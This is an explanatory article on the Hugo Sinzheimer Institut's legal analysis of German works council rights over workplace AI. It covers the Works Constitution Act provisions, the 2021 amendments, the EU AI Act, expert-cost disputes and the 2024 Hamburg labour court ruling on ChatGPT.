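# The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut on works council rights over AI in Germany

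## The institute, the works council and the four provisions at issue

The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut (HSI) is a labour-law research institute in Frankfurt am Main. It belongs to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung, the research foundation of Germany's trade union confederation, the Deutscher Gewerkschaftsbund (DGB). A works council is the body that employees elect to represent them at their workplace. Since 2019 the HSI's lawyers have written regularly on what a works council can demand when the employer brings in artificial intelligence, such as software that sorts job applicants, routes parcel drivers or predicts which employees are thinking of leaving.

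Their arguments depend mostly on one statute, the Works Constitution Act (Betriebsverfassungsgesetz, BetrVG), which sets out what works councils may know, discuss, veto and help decide. Its main versions date from 1952 and 1972. Parliament first added the words "artificial intelligence" to it in 2021.

### Works councils and who has one

A works council (Betriebsrat) is separate from the union, though many of its members also belong to one. The whole workforce elects the council, union members or not, and it has legally defined rights of participation but no right to strike (Klengel and Wenckebach 2021, *Artificial intelligence, work, power imbalance and democracy*). Pay and the length of the working week remain mainly a matter for the unions and their collective agreements.

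Employees can elect a council in any private-sector workplace that normally has at least five permanent staff. They can vote from the age of 16, and candidates must be 18 and have worked there for six months, according to *Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz*, the DGB's guide to the 2021 changes. Agency workers can vote too if their assignment lasts longer than three months. Public authorities have staff councils (Personalräte) under separate laws. The BetrVG does not cover religious communities or their charitable and educational institutions. The Protestant and Catholic welfare organisations, Diakonie and Caritas, together employ more than 1.3 million people.

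A workplace above the threshold gets a council only if someone in the workforce or the union starts the process, and some employers obstruct this. The WSI (2026), the HSI's sister institute for economic and social research, points out that no authority can demand or force an election if none takes place.

Most employees do not have a works council. *Tarifbindung und betriebliche Interessenvertretung* (Hohendanner and Kohaut 2025) gives the most recent figures, based on the annual employer survey of the IAB, Germany's institute for employment research. In 2024, 37 per cent of private-sector employees in workplaces with five or more staff had a works council, down from 49 per cent in 1996. Only 7 per cent of those workplaces had one, down from 12 per cent. (The figure of 43 per cent of employees that is also cited includes public-sector staff councils.) The share of employees is higher than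 the share of workplaces largely because larger workplaces are more likely to have a council. Counting staff councils as well, 2 per cent of workplaces with five to nine employees have a representative body, compared with 74 per cent of those with more than 200. In finance and insurance, 69 per cent of employees have such a body, compared with 16 per cent in retail. Where there is no council, nobody can exercise the rights described below.

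### The ladder of rights

The BetrVG gives the council stronger rights on some subjects than on others, and it helps to picture them as a ladder.

The council's weakest right is the right to information. The employer must inform it fully and in good time about planned technical equipment, working procedures and staffing. A council that gets too little information can ask the labour court to order disclosure. If it wins, it gets the documents but no say over the plan.

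Consultation, the next right, requires the employer to discuss the plan with the council, but the employer normally makes the final decision alone, even if the two still disagree. Vocational training is a partial exception. Since 2021, if talks on training fail, either side has been able to call in the conciliation committee (Einigungsstelle), a panel with equal numbers from both sides and a neutral chair. The committee must try to help the two sides agree, but it cannot impose an agreement on this subject.

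With a veto, the council can withhold its consent, and the employer must then go to a labour court and persuade it to override the refusal. This applies to hirings and transfers in companies with more than 20 employees, where the council may refuse only on grounds listed in the statute. The DGB guide sets out another case, §103, under which an employer needs the council's consent to dismiss a works council member without notice. The court can replace that consent if the dismissal is justified in all the circumstances.

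Codetermination is the works council's strongest form of participation. According to Klengel and Wenckebach, the employer may not use software subject to codetermination until the council consents or the conciliation committee substitutes its own decision. The committee can set the terms of use, including which data the software may process, who sees the results and when they must be deleted, whereas a labour court reviewing a veto decides only whether the refusal was lawful.

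§76 BetrVG sets out the conciliation committee's procedure. The employer and the works council each appoint the same number of members and agree on an impartial chair. If they cannot agree, the labour court appoints the chair and, if necessary, sets the number of members. On codetermined matters, either side can start proceedings alone. After oral deliberation, the members vote, at first without the chair. If there is no majority, they deliberate again and the chair votes in the second round, so in a deadlock the chair's view tends to decide. The committee must weigh the interests of the business against those of the affected employees. The chair signs the written decision, which replaces an agreement between the parties, and the employer pays the costs. On other matters, the committee can act only if both sides want it to, and its ruling binds them only if they accept it in advance or afterwards,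 unless the statute provides otherwise.

Either side can still go to court. If it thinks the committee struck an unreasonable balance, it has two weeks to complain, and the court checks only whether the committee overstepped its discretion. But courts review the committee's decision in full on questions of law, as Klengel (2023) reminded the Bundestag, the federal parliament, in *Stellungnahme des Hugo Sinzheimer Instituts für Arbeits- und Sozialrecht der Hans-Böckler-Stiftung*. The distinction is important for AI because whether a system triggers a codetermination right is a question of law.

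Even the council's strongest right lets it share in a decision but not decide alone. The usual result is a works agreement (Betriebsvereinbarung), a written contract between employer and council that binds everyone it covers in the workplace. Klengel notes that the council must negotiate to get one, that the process ends with the council's consent or a committee ruling, and that this right covers only defined subjects, at present mainly "social matters" such as workplace rules and monitoring technology. Much of the legal argument about AI is therefore about which right applies to a particular system.

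### The institute and its authors

The institute is named after Hugo Sinzheimer (1875–1945), the jurist who developed the theory of the binding collective agreement and helped write freedom of association into the Weimar constitution. The Otto-Brenner-Stiftung, the research foundation of the metalworkers' union IG Metall, set up the institute in 2010, and it has been part of the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung since the beginning of 2018. The Hans-Böckler-Stiftung gets much of its money from employee representatives on company supervisory boards, who pass on most of their fees.

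Thomas Klebe built up the institute and led it with Marlene Schmidt. Johanna Wenckebach took over on 1 July 2019, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Dr. Johanna Wenckebach wird ab 1. Juli neue Leiterin des Hugo Sinzheimer* (2019). She came from IG Metall, where she had worked on collective bargaining, and returned there as legal counsel at the start of 2024. Ernesto Klengel, who had been at the institute since 2019, stood in for her and became director that March, according to the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's *Dr. Ernesto Klengel leitet das Hugo Sinzheimer Institut* (2024). Klebe's ties to IG Metall go back decades. His *Publikationsverzeichnis* lists a 1987 newspaper article on splitting up companies "from the point of view of IG Metall". He and Wenckebach also helped draft the union confederation's bill for a new BetrVG.

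The institute works for the employees' side, so it helps to distinguish its reports of court decisions from its legal arguments. The reports give case numbers, so anyone can check them. When its authors argue for a reading of an unclear provision, or for a new right, they are making the employees' case. They also sometimes cite work from a fairly small circle of people. Klengel told the Bundestag that the amendments of 2001 and 2021 were piecemeal, and supported this with a legal commentary, co-edited by Klebe, that uses the word "Reförmchen" (a mini-reform).

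The institute does not, however, endorse everything that would give councils more to do. The 2023 statement dealt with motions by the left-wing party Die Linke, one of which would have sent more legal disputes to the conciliation committee. Klengel doubted that this would speed anything up, because the courts would still review the rulings in full and the committee would just add another stage. He was also wary of a public register of works councils, because someone could use it for repression.

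The institute's main texts on AI, in order:

- 2019: Klebe's article *Künstliche Intelligenz – eine Herausforderung für die Mitbestimmung* ("a challenge for codetermination"), in the journal *Soziales Recht*.
- 2021: Klengel and Wenckebach's article in English, which compares the German rules with the European Commission's draft AI law.
- 2023: Waas (2023), in *Künstliche Intelligenz und Arbeitsrecht*, expert report no. 46 in the HSI's series, on AI across the whole of labour law.
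- 2023: Klengel's written statement to the Bundestag's labour committee, on reform of the BetrVG in general.
- 2024: Klengel's chapter in a practice guide.
- 2025: *KI im Betrieb* ("AI in the workplace"), a book edited by the labour lawyer Wolfgang Däubler and Klengel.

Not all of these publications express the institute's own opinion. Klebe, Wenckebach and Klengel wrote as its staff, but Bernd Waas is a professor at Goethe University Frankfurt, and the conclusions of his report are his own. Wenckebach's preface to the report goes no further than calling codetermination a central factor in a humane world of work. Waas explains at the outset that he gives more space to the risks of AI than to its opportunities because labour law exists to protect the employee, who is typically the weaker party.

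### What Klebe asked for in 2019

Klebe's article appeared two years before the law changed, so it gives a baseline. The foundation's newsletter, Böckler Impuls, summarised it in *Algorithmen sind ein Fall für den Betriebsrat* (2019). Klebe argued that AI was already in use, in driverless transport systems, automatic translation, call-centre chatbots and the preselection of job applicants, and that works councils already had some rights they could use. They could insist on early information, propose ways of saving jobs and call in experts. If employees risked becoming unable to do their work, the council could demand training for them. It had a codetermination right over the assessment of health risks, where Klebe wanted it to ask how stressful it is to have a computer as a boss. In principle, it could also codetermine any application that processed data traceable to individuals.

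He also advised councils to use those rights to press for anonymised data, fixed deletion dates and a ban on using the results to check performance. Where an algorithm played a part in personnel decisions, he advised them to examine it for discrimination and confine it to preselection.

Böckler Impuls reports that he also asked parliament for full codetermination on safeguarding jobs, on staffing levels and the organisation of work, and on data protection. He wanted councils to have a general right of initiative on training and on monitoring technology, so that they could open negotiations without waiting for a proposal from the employer. He called a separate statute on employee data "sensible and overdue".

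The remaining proposals had little to do with works councils. Klebe found the draft ethics guidelines of the European Commission's expert group inadequate and asked for binding law that would ban complete personality profiles and the use of employees' health data, and require a human to take the final decision on matters such as hiring. He also recommended a Hippocratic oath for computer scientists. The view that workplace bargaining is not enough has persisted at the institute. Klengel (2026), in *Heute diskutieren über die Lösungen von morgen*, writes that works councils do their best to limit the risks of AI, but that standards that apply beyond the single company will be indispensable in the medium term.

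### The 2021 Modernisation Act and the four provisions

The change in the law grew out of the AI strategy of November 2018, in which the federal government held that involving works councils early would make employees more willing to accept AI. The labour ministry took the lead, and on 31 March 2021 the government (Bundesregierung) sent parliament its *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Förderung der Betriebsratswahlen und der Betriebsratsarbeit* (2021), the bill that became the 2021 Modernisation Act (Betriebsrätemodernisierungsgesetz). The Act came into force on 18 June 2021. AI was one of several subjects it covered, along with easier council elections, video meetings and a new codetermination right over how mobile work is organised.

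Four provisions of the BetrVG carry most of the argument about AI:

- Under §87(1) no. 6, the monitoring right, the employer needs the council's agreement to introduce or use technical devices intended to monitor employees' behaviour or performance.
- Under §80(3) the council can bring in an outside expert where its work requires one, and since 2021 the law has treated that requirement as met when the council has to assess the introduction or use of AI.
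- Under §90 the employer must inform the council about planned changes to equipment and working procedures and discuss them with it, and since 2021 the wording has expressly included the use of AI.
- Under §95(2a), new in 2021, the council's rights over selection guidelines, the general criteria for hiring, transferring, regrading or dismissing people, also apply when AI helps to draw those criteria up.

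The Act amended the last three provisions. It did not change the 1970s wording of the monitoring right, the only one of the four that a works council can use to block software across a workplace.

The Bundesregierung described the three changes in modest terms. It wrote that the bill "lays down" the rule on experts, but that it "clarifies" the position under §90 and "ensures" that the existing rights over selection guidelines continue to apply. On that account, only the rule on experts alters what a council can get. The cost estimate also suggests that the changes are small. It is about four million euros a year for all German businesses, and that sum also covers mobile work and the new mediation on training.

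Very little of Klebe's list became law. He had asked for a general right of initiative on training, but councils got mediation. They got no new codetermination right on staffing levels, work organisation or data protection. The DGB welcomed the easier access to experts but judged the Act as a whole at most a small step in the right direction. It had wanted a compulsory right of codetermination over the process of introducing AI.

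## Learning what the employer plans and bringing in an expert

Under §80(2) BetrVG, the employer must inform the works council fully and in good time about everything the council needs to know for its statutory tasks, and must hand over the necessary documents at any time on request. One of those tasks is checking that the employer obeys the laws that protect employees, including data protection law. The council can therefore ask about a program that processes staff data without first proving that it has a veto or codetermination right over the program.

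Under §90, the employer must tell the council in good time about planned buildings, technical installations, working procedures and workplaces, and must provide the relevant documents without being asked. A 2021 amendment added AI to the item on working procedures, §90(1) no. 3. The meaning of "in good time" follows from §90(2), which requires the employer to discuss the plan and its effects on employees, especially on the kind of work they do and the demands of that work, early enough for the council's suggestions and objections to influence the planning. The statute sets no deadline in days or weeks, but an employer who presents route-planning software to the council after signing the contract and fixing the launch date has probably done so too late.

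Neither provision lists the documents. For the route-planning software, a council would want the vendor's description of its functions, the personal data it processes, the people who can see the results and the expected effect on shifts and staffing. The Hugo Sinzheimer Institut's *Betriebsratsrechte beim Personalmanagement mit KI* (2025), conference slides by a guest lawyer from outside the institute, adds three other provisions that require the employer to share information. Under §92 the employer must inform the council about staff planning. Under §106(2) it must inform the economic committee, which exists in larger companies, about economic matters and their effect on staff planning. Under §99(1) it must supply the documents on each hiring.

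Sometimes the employer does not have the papers either. As a rule the council can demand documents that exist, but cannot make the employer write new ones. Klengel and Wenckebach report that it is often unclear what an IT tool actually does, and that some employers disclaim responsibility because somebody else developed it. They wanted EU law to rule out that excuse, at least as far as a system can be explained at all. (A council can also press for disclosure clauses in the purchase contract, but that belongs to the negotiations.)

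Klengel and Wenckebach write, without giving figures, that councils also often hear about new technology too late to assess the consequences, and that employers often disregard council rights altogether, especially in small and medium-sized companies. An employer who informs the council late, incompletely or falsely under §90 risks a fine of up to €10,000 under §121 BetrVG, but the fine does not prevent the employer from introducing the software.

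### Whether the AI wording in §90 changed anything

The German government called the wording a clarification because, according to the explanatory memorandum to its bill, employers already had to inform and consult the works council when planning working procedures. It added that the representatives of employees with disabilities should also be involved from the planning stage. Klengel and Wenckebach also see the change as an important clarification of what most lawyers already thought.

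In *Belastungsmoratorium umsetzen* (2021), written for the Bundestag hearing on the bill on 17 May 2021, the employers' confederation, the Bundesvereinigung der Deutschen Arbeitgeberverbände (BDA), conceded that §90(1) no. 3 already covered an AI system that changes how employees carry out a task. Because the old law already covered such systems, the BDA feared that the added words might be read as extending the council's rights. It was particularly worried about a codetermination right over the algorithm or its criteria, which employers could not honour because vendors treat the algorithm as a trade secret.

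That fear is hard to reconcile with §90, which requires the employer to inform the council and discuss its plans but does not let the council block them. Trade secrets are a more practical problem, because an employer cannot pass on information that the vendor has withheld. If the employer has the information, secrecy is a weaker reason to keep it from the council, because council members must keep trade secrets too.

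### What the EU AI Act adds

The EU AI Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689) should make it harder for employers to say they have no documents. Its main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. In employment, these include systems intended for selecting applicants, deciding on promotion or dismissal, allocating tasks based on individual behaviour or personal traits, and monitoring and evaluating performance. Exceptions include systems that perform only a narrow procedural task, but a system that profiles people always counts as high-risk.

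Under Article 13, the provider of a high-risk system must supply instructions for use that describe its intended purpose, capabilities and limitations. Under Article 26, the employer must follow them. The guest lawyer concludes in the slides that the employer will have these instructions and that the works council can demand them under §80(2), because it needs them to check whether the employer is complying. The argument seems sound, but it depends on the system being high-risk. That may be disputed too, since the classification depends on what the system is "intended" to do. The lawyer thinks the provider's purpose must decide this, which in the end means that the system's capabilities decide it.

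Article 26(7) requires the employer to notify workers' representatives and the affected workers before using a high-risk system at the workplace. §90 already gives a German works council more, because it applies during planning, whereas an employer could satisfy Article 26(7) shortly before the launch. The article matters more where there is no council, because the employer must also tell the employees themselves. In 2021 Klengel and Wenckebach criticised the Commission's draft for not mentioning collective rights and asked that representatives get access to the data used to train and test such systems, which Article 26(7) does not grant.

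Employers do not have to comply with either duty yet. The Act as adopted in 2024 set a starting date of 2 August 2026 for high-risk systems in employment, but in 2026 the European Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone it to 2 December 2027. Until then, a works council that wants the vendor's instructions has to rely on the BetrVG alone. The Act does not displace BetrVG rights, since Article 2(11) lets member states keep rules that are more favourable to workers.

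### The right to an expert

Documents help only if somebody on the council can understand them. §80(3) has long allowed a council to bring in an expert at the employer's expense if the council needs the expert for its work and first reaches an agreement with the employer.

Before 2021 councils often had trouble with the first condition. The BDA cites two decisions of the Federal Labour Court, from 1992 and 2005, under which a council with questions about IT first had to use the knowledge available inside the company and could ask for an external expert only if that proved insufficient.

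For AI, the 2021 Modernisation Act removed this hurdle by presuming that the expert is necessary. The federal government wrote that councils undeniably needed support on the subject and that arguments about necessity should now stop. The presumption covers only the expert's work on AI, so a council that also wants advice on the pension scheme, for example, must justify that separately. It does not cover a second expert on the same AI question. Employer and council can also agree on a standing expert, whom the council can consult at short notice without seeking a new agreement each time.

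The second condition, agreement between the two sides, remains. The Bundesregierung said in the memorandum that they would now only have to agree on the person and the cost. In practice they also have to agree on what the expert will examine, because the number of days depends on it. The BDA insists that the employer must know who the expert is, what the fee will be and what the work covers.

If the employer refuses, the council can ask the labour court to replace the missing agreement. The conciliation committee cannot impose a solution, because this is not a codetermined matter. A council that hires the expert anyway takes a considerable risk, since without an agreement or a court decision the employer does not have to pay.

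In a hypothetical example, a parcel company informs its works council on 1 February 2027 that it plans to introduce route-planning software based on machine learning on 1 June. On 15 February the council resolves to bring in a computer scientist for three days at €1,200 a day, €3,600 in total, to find out which driver data the software evaluates and whether it ranks the drivers.

If the employer agrees on 1 March, the expert reports on 22 March, and the council has ten weeks to raise objections or negotiate before the launch.

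Now suppose the employer offers to pay for only one day, at €833, the figure in the government's cost estimate. It cannot argue that the council needs no expert. The council applies to the labour court on 8 March, and the court rules in its favour on 14 June. By then the software has been running for two weeks if the council has only a right to be consulted. If the software is subject to codetermination, the employer has had to wait, and its refusal to pay another €2,767 has delayed its own project.

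Three months may be optimistic, because the employer can appeal. In *Stellungnahme*, Kummert (2021), a Berlin lawyer who advises works councils, told the Bundestag that proceedings to appoint an electoral board could take about a year or more through two levels of court. Those are different disputes, but a similar delay would be too long for a council that needs an expert on a system due in the summer. The council can apply for an interim order if it can show that the matter is urgent.

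### What counts as AI

All this assumes that the software is AI, but the BetrVG does not define the term. The Bundesregierung wrote in the memorandum only that AI systems could be pure software or embedded in hardware, which does not help to distinguish them from other programs.

The BVAU, the association of in-house labour lawyers, who deal with works councils on behalf of companies, predicted in its *Stellungnahme* (2021) that employers and councils would argue about whether a given program was AI, because the term was undefined. It wrote that many manufacturers advertise products as "AI" that contain only the undisclosed algorithms of standard software. The word "expert" was also undefined, so there could be disputes over whether a particular consultant qualified. The BDA also complained that AI was undefined, but thought the BetrVG would be the wrong place for a definition. It considered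 it often scarcely possible to separate AI tools from software in general.

The gap matters less than these complaints suggest, because most of the council's rights do not depend on whether software counts as AI. If the route-planning software turns out to be a conventional program, the employer must still inform the council about it under §90, as a technical installation or a change in working procedures, and §80(2) applies in any case. The council loses only the presumption in §80(3) that it needs an expert. It can still ask for one, but must show the need, and the employer can again point to its own IT department.

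Article 3(1) of the EU AI Act describes AI as a machine-based system that works with some autonomy and infers from its inputs how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. The recitals exclude systems that only execute rules written entirely by people. Software that learns from past deliveries which driver should take which route would therefore be AI, but a program that assigns routes by postcode from a fixed table would not. A labour court could use the EU definition as a guide but would not be bound by it, because the BetrVG does not refer to it and the Bundestag added the term "AI" to the German statute three years before the EU adopted the definition.

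An employer who markets or buys a product as "AI" will presumably find it awkward to deny that it is AI when the works council asks for an expert. The BVAU's remark about advertising is therefore a warning to employers as much as to councils.

### Cost, delay and the case for outside help

The employers' main objection in 2021 was the cost. The federal government had estimated that the new rule on experts would cost the whole economy about €1.14 million a year, based on a long chain of assumptions. Of 108,000 workplaces with a council, 52.9 per cent had dealt with new technology in 2016, and 60 per cent of those had not used an expert. Two per cent of that group said the employer had prevented it, and the government assumed that another 2 per cent would use the new rule. That gave 1,371 councils, each using one expert for one day at €833.

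The BVAU accepted the number of councils but not the rest of the estimate. Courts pay IT experts €125 an hour, or €1,000 a day, and experts charge more on the open market. The association concluded from the introduction of SAP business software and ISDN telephone lines in the 1980s and 1990s that an expert would need three or four days per case, for a total of €4.1 million to €5.5 million a year. The BDA knew of advisers who charged councils up to €1,700 a day. At that rate and four days each, the same 1,371 cases would cost about €9.3 million.

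One day seems too little to examine an unfamiliar system, and the employers' figures are probably closer to the truth, but they still come to only €3,000 to €6,800 per case. That is a real expense for a small company, as the BDA said, but modest compared with the cost of introducing most personnel software. The more serious complaint is that the law sets no upper limit. The BVAU asked for a cap on the expert's time and considered an unlimited entitlement constitutionally doubtful. However, the requirement that the employer and council agree on the cost already limits spending, since the employer can refuse an excessive offer and leave the council to persuade a court.

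The employers also doubted that councils needed the help. According to the BVAU, most councils now had members with enough technical knowledge and could also ask for knowledgeable colleagues to assist them. In most fields, disputes over outside experts arose only in individual cases. The BDA wanted the statute to give priority to in-house experts, arguing that they knew the company's requirements best. Parliament did not adopt that proposal.

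Klengel and Wenckebach, by contrast, write that many councils lack the resources to deal with the number and complexity of the systems in use, and that democratic rights make sense only if the people who hold them have access to expertise and somebody pays for it. An in-house IT specialist can explain how a system works, but may have chosen it, and in any case depends on the same employer. The government's figures give the BVAU some support on one point, since only 2 per cent of the councils that had not used an expert blamed the employer. That figure does not show how many councils never asked because they expected a refusal.

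To reduce delay, the BDA proposed deadlines for the whole of the BetrVG. It cited a rule in force between 1996 and 1998 that had limited one type of negotiation to three months, including the conciliation committee. The BVAU suggested that a federal commission, possibly with equal numbers from both sides, could certify AI products as safe for use, since companies would keep discussing the same ones. Klengel and Wenckebach thought that advice would still be necessary even with certification. They also disagreed that councils hold back technology. In their view, councils that persistently ask questions often make the use of AI more rational, because many employers have no clear plan for it themselves. The Bundesregierung expected quick access to an expert to help employers get a decision sooner.

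The bill provided for an evaluation five years after the Act came into force, so it was due in June 2026. The evaluation was to cover, among other things, whether the new rules had helped councils deal with IT, and to draw on a survey of councils and statements from the unions.

### Dropping the prior agreement

If the need for the employer's agreement is the remaining obstacle, the simplest reform is to abolish that requirement. Die Linke proposed this in 2021 and again in 2023. The BDA objected that the employer pays for the expert and must be able to check beforehand whether one is necessary.

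In his 2023 statement to the Bundestag, Klengel called the proposal sensible in one line of a list of measures. He supported it for experts of every kind, not just AI experts, including those whose necessity the council still has to prove. §111 of the BetrVG already lets a council in a company with more than 300 employees hire an adviser without prior agreement when the employer plans a major restructuring. Under the proposal, the employer could still contest the bill afterwards, so the reform would mainly change who has to go to court and when. In the parcel company's case, the expert would start work in February and any argument over the €3,600 would come later.

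Klengel notes in a footnote that Parliament could also give the conciliation committee discretion in disputes over experts. Today such a dispute is purely a question of law, so the courts would review the committee's ruling in full. Klengel calls the change "conceivable" as a matter of legal technique but doesn't go as far as recommending it.

The cost would be a difficulty. The German federal government estimated an average of €7,500 for conciliation proceedings, and the BVAU estimated between €10,000 and €25,000. Both estimates are at least twice the expert's fee in the example. Since employers pay for the committee, many would presumably agree to the expert instead, and councils might get their advice sooner, without the committee having to meet.

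## Establishing whether the works council must consent

Once a works council knows what a program does, it has to work out whether the employer may introduce it without the council's consent. For most software, that depends on the council's co-determination right over monitoring technology in §87(1) no. 6 BetrVG. For tools that help choose whom to hire, transfer or dismiss, §95 BetrVG also matters.

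### How "intended" came to mean "suitable"

§87(1) no. 6 covers the introduction and use of technical devices "intended to monitor the behaviour or performance of the employees". Since 1975, the Federal Labour Court (Bundesarbeitsgericht) has held that a device meets this test if it is objectively suitable for monitoring, whatever the employer intends. A literal reading would include a camera above the till but hardly an email program, because employers don't buy email programs to monitor staff. Under the court's reading, the employer needs the council's consent even if it promises never to open the program's log files.

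The court defines monitoring as gathering information about employees' behaviour or performance and, usually, recording it so that someone can look at it later. The device must itself collect, store or process the data automatically. The provision therefore covers a till that records which cashier made which sale, but not a supervisor with a stopwatch and a notebook.

Most office software falls within it too, because almost any program with user accounts records who logged in and who changed which file. This is true whether the program runs on the company's computers or in a browser. In 2016 the court applied the right to an employer's Facebook page on which visitors could comment on the staff, and in 2018 it declined to exempt an everyday Excel spreadsheet used to record attendance. In 2022 it applied the right to Microsoft Office 365.

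Employers' organisations dislike this case law but generally advise their members to follow it. Südwesttextil's *KI in der Arbeitswelt* (2025), a position paper by a textile employers' association, accepts that any AI system that makes monitoring even theoretically possible comes under no. 6, so employers will regularly need consent. Some labour lawyers object that the right has become boundless in a digital workplace, and the wording of the statute supports them.

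The Federal Administrative Court, which hears disputes about staff councils in public authorities, has moved towards a narrower test. In two May 2023 decisions on authorities' social media pages, it asked whether monitoring was probable enough that a reasonable observer would have cause to fear it. In slides for the Hugo Sinzheimer Institut, the guest lawyer calls that approach wrong. The court's approach does not bind the labour courts, but an employer could ask them to adopt it.

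### What the council can do if the employer goes ahead anyway

An employer who skips this step may have to switch the software off. Covington's *Works Council Rights in AI Implementation Projects* (2026), a law firm's guide for employers, explains that the works council can ask the labour court for an injunction to stop a rollout or suspend a system already in use until the employer has completed the codetermination process.

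A court may also find that individual employees did not have to follow instructions based on the system. If unapproved route-planning software sends a parcel driver on an extra round, the company may be unable to discipline the driver for refusing. According to Covington, a council elected after a system is already running can still claim codetermination over it.

According to the guide, the governing coalition wants to make it easier and faster for employers to introduce AI while respecting codetermination, and it expects employers' associations and unions to develop proposals. As of July 2026, codetermination rights had not changed.

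### The Hamburg decision on ChatGPT

In the first known case on ChatGPT and codetermination (24 BVGa 1/24), the Hamburg labour court refused on 16 January 2024 to issue an urgent order against the use of ChatGPT and similar tools at a global medical technology manufacturer. The manufacturer's group works council, which represents employees across the group's companies, had requested the order.

Fingerle and Schubert (2024), two lawyers who summarised the case, show that its facts were unusual. The company encouraged its staff to use generative AI but did not require it. It published guidelines on the intranet, installed nothing and provided no company accounts. Employees who wanted to use ChatGPT opened it in a web browser, set up a private account and paid any costs themselves. The company did not know who had an account, when they used it or what they typed into it. The browser recorded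 usage data, but a works agreement for the whole group already covered browsers.

On 18 December 2023 the council demanded that the company block the tools until there was a works agreement on AI, and that it take the guidelines off the intranet. In court it relied on three codetermination rights and on the employer's duty to inform and consult it under §90. The court rejected all its applications:

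- Workplace order, §87(1) no. 1: This right covers rules on how employees behave and get along in the workplace. The court held that the guidelines dealt with how employees did their work, which the employer may decide alone.
- Monitoring, §87(1) no. 6: Any pressure from monitoring came from the provider of ChatGPT, since the employer had no access to the data. The council had already exercised its right over the browser by concluding the group agreement. Employees also had to label work they had produced with AI, but they did so by hand, so no technical device was monitoring them.
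- Health protection, §87(1) no. 7: The council had not described any specific danger to employees.
- Information and consultation, §90: The court left open whether the company had broken this duty, because a single breach would not have justified the orders the council wanted.

The holding on health reflects what the council failed to put forward, so a council with evidence of stress, perhaps from its own expert, could raise the point again.

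Employers' lawyers disagree about what follows from the holding on workplace order. Buse's *ChatGPT & co. at work* generalises it and advises that internal rules on generative AI basically need no consent. Covington, writing two years later, still lists clear rules on the use of AI tools as a codetermined matter, with a high risk for employers who ignore it. Covington's advice seems safer, since AI guidelines can easily contain both kinds of rule. An instruction to check every AI-written text for errors concerns the work, but a duty to report colleagues who break the guidelines looks much more like workplace order.

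On monitoring, the decision is hard to reconcile with earlier rulings of the Federal Labour Court. In 1987 that court held that an employer does not escape codetermination merely by having another company process the data. In 2004, in a case about employees who had to use a customer's fingerprint scanner, it held that it made no difference whether their own employer could see the data. In the Hamburg case, however, nobody had to use ChatGPT, which may matter. Most academic commentators approved of the result. They argued that the BetrVG regulates relations between the employer and the council, so pressure from a software company is irrelevant. But they too stressed that the facts were unusual.

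Orrick's *AI and German Co-Determination* (2024), another law firm's note for employers, gives three reasons for the outcome: ChatGPT was not installed on company devices, employees used private accounts, and an agreement already existed. HR Policy Global's *Germany* (2024) draws conditions from the ruling for employers who want to avoid negotiations: staff must use private accounts, and the employer must not install the software, monitor network traffic or have a contract with OpenAI for log data. Many companies will find those conditions unattractive, because the employer would have almost no way to check whether employees are pasting customer files or trade secrets into the tool.

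### Däubler's objection

Wolfgang Däubler criticized the decision in August 2025 in the Hans-Böckler-Stiftung's podcast episode *Wie KI die Arbeitswelt verändert* (2025). Däubler, a former Bremen law professor who advises works councils, is Klengel's co-editor but is not on the institute's staff. He called the case very atypical, because the council had already used up its right over internet access and the employer could not access the accounts.

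He got one detail wrong, or at least differs from the published accounts. He said that the company paid for employees' licences, whereas Fingerle and Schubert, and Schulke and Papke in *Germany*, write that employees paid. If the company had paid, it might well have learned who had an account, and the court's reasoning would have been a little weaker.

Däubler's main objection is that the court looked only at what ChatGPT records about the person using it. If everyone can use ChatGPT, supervisors and the personnel department can give it a document that an employee has written and ask whether anything in it is contradictory or implausible. He argues that this makes ChatGPT a device suitable for monitoring performance, a point the court did not discuss. He concludes that in practice the council almost always has a codetermination right when a company uses ChatGPT.

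The court's reasoning that the employer had no access to the data does not answer this, because a supervisor who types in the question also reads the answer. Older case law also supports Däubler. In a 1984 case about service technicians' reports, the Federal Labour Court held that a computer system can be a monitoring device even if people enter the data by hand, at least where the program turns those data into statements about individual employees' performance.

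An employer could reply that the 1984 system was programmed to produce such statements, whereas a general chatbot does so only when asked. It could add that Däubler's reading would extend the right to almost all software. That is true, but the court's decisions on Excel and Office 365 suggest that this does not worry it much. The first argument is stronger, and a labour court that adopted the Federal Administrative Court's probability test might accept it if nothing suggests that supervisors use the chatbot this way.

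Däubler is therefore very likely right that employers need the works council's consent before supervisors use ChatGPT to check staff. He also claims that the mere possibility of such checks makes nearly every use of ChatGPT subject to codetermination. This follows from a strict application of the "suitable" test, but the Hamburg court did not apply the test so strictly, and another court might not either. The Hamburg ruling does not bind other courts, because it came from a court of first instance deciding an urgent application.

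### Three ways of using the same tool

Suppose a company has 50 service technicians who write up their visits with the help of ChatGPT.

In the first version, employees use private accounts, the company sees nothing of what they do in them, and an agreement on the browser is in place. These are the facts of the Hamburg case, and an employer relying on it can introduce the tool without the works council's consent, subject to Däubler's objection. Without the agreement on the browser, the council could at least demand negotiations about the browser's records, such as who visited which site and for how long.

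In the second version, the company buys 50 licences, and the council must consent because an administrator can see who uses the tool, how often and perhaps for what. Fingerle and Schubert consider it obvious that the result would be different if the employer provided the accounts and could access and evaluate the data, and they compare such accounts to Office 365. The contents of a document can reveal as much as a log. CMS's *IT-Mitbestimmung und KI*, also written from the employers' side, gives the example of meeting minutes generated by Microsoft's assistant Copilot, which show who said what.

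A company can try to avoid this by not keeping logs. The University of Hamburg did so in April 2024 when it gave its staff access to a version of ChatGPT through one central account. It said it stored neither logins nor prompts. It did not involve the staff council because it saw no way of monitoring anyone. The university falls under a different statute, but the same reasoning could apply to a private company if the system really keeps no such data. The login system used to access the tool would need a separate check, since it can record who signed in.

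In the third version, the head of service pastes a month's reports from five technicians into ChatGPT and asks which of them contradict themselves and whose are the worst. The software is then assessing named employees for their superior, so the company needs the works council's consent even if the technicians' own use of ChatGPT is not subject to codetermination. The type of account should not change this, but if the manager uses a private one, the council may never find out, and the company may say it knew nothing about it.

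A council that does find out might do better to apply for a narrower order than the Hamburg council did, which wanted the tools banned for everybody. An order that stops supervisors from using AI to evaluate employees' work until there is an agreement would be easier to justify, because that use most clearly amounts to monitoring.

### Selection guidelines

The monitoring right protects employees, so a tool does not trigger it by evaluating outside applicants. The guest lawyer's slides mention only one way to extend that protection to external hiring, a voluntary agreement under §88 BetrVG, and leave open whether even this is still possible.

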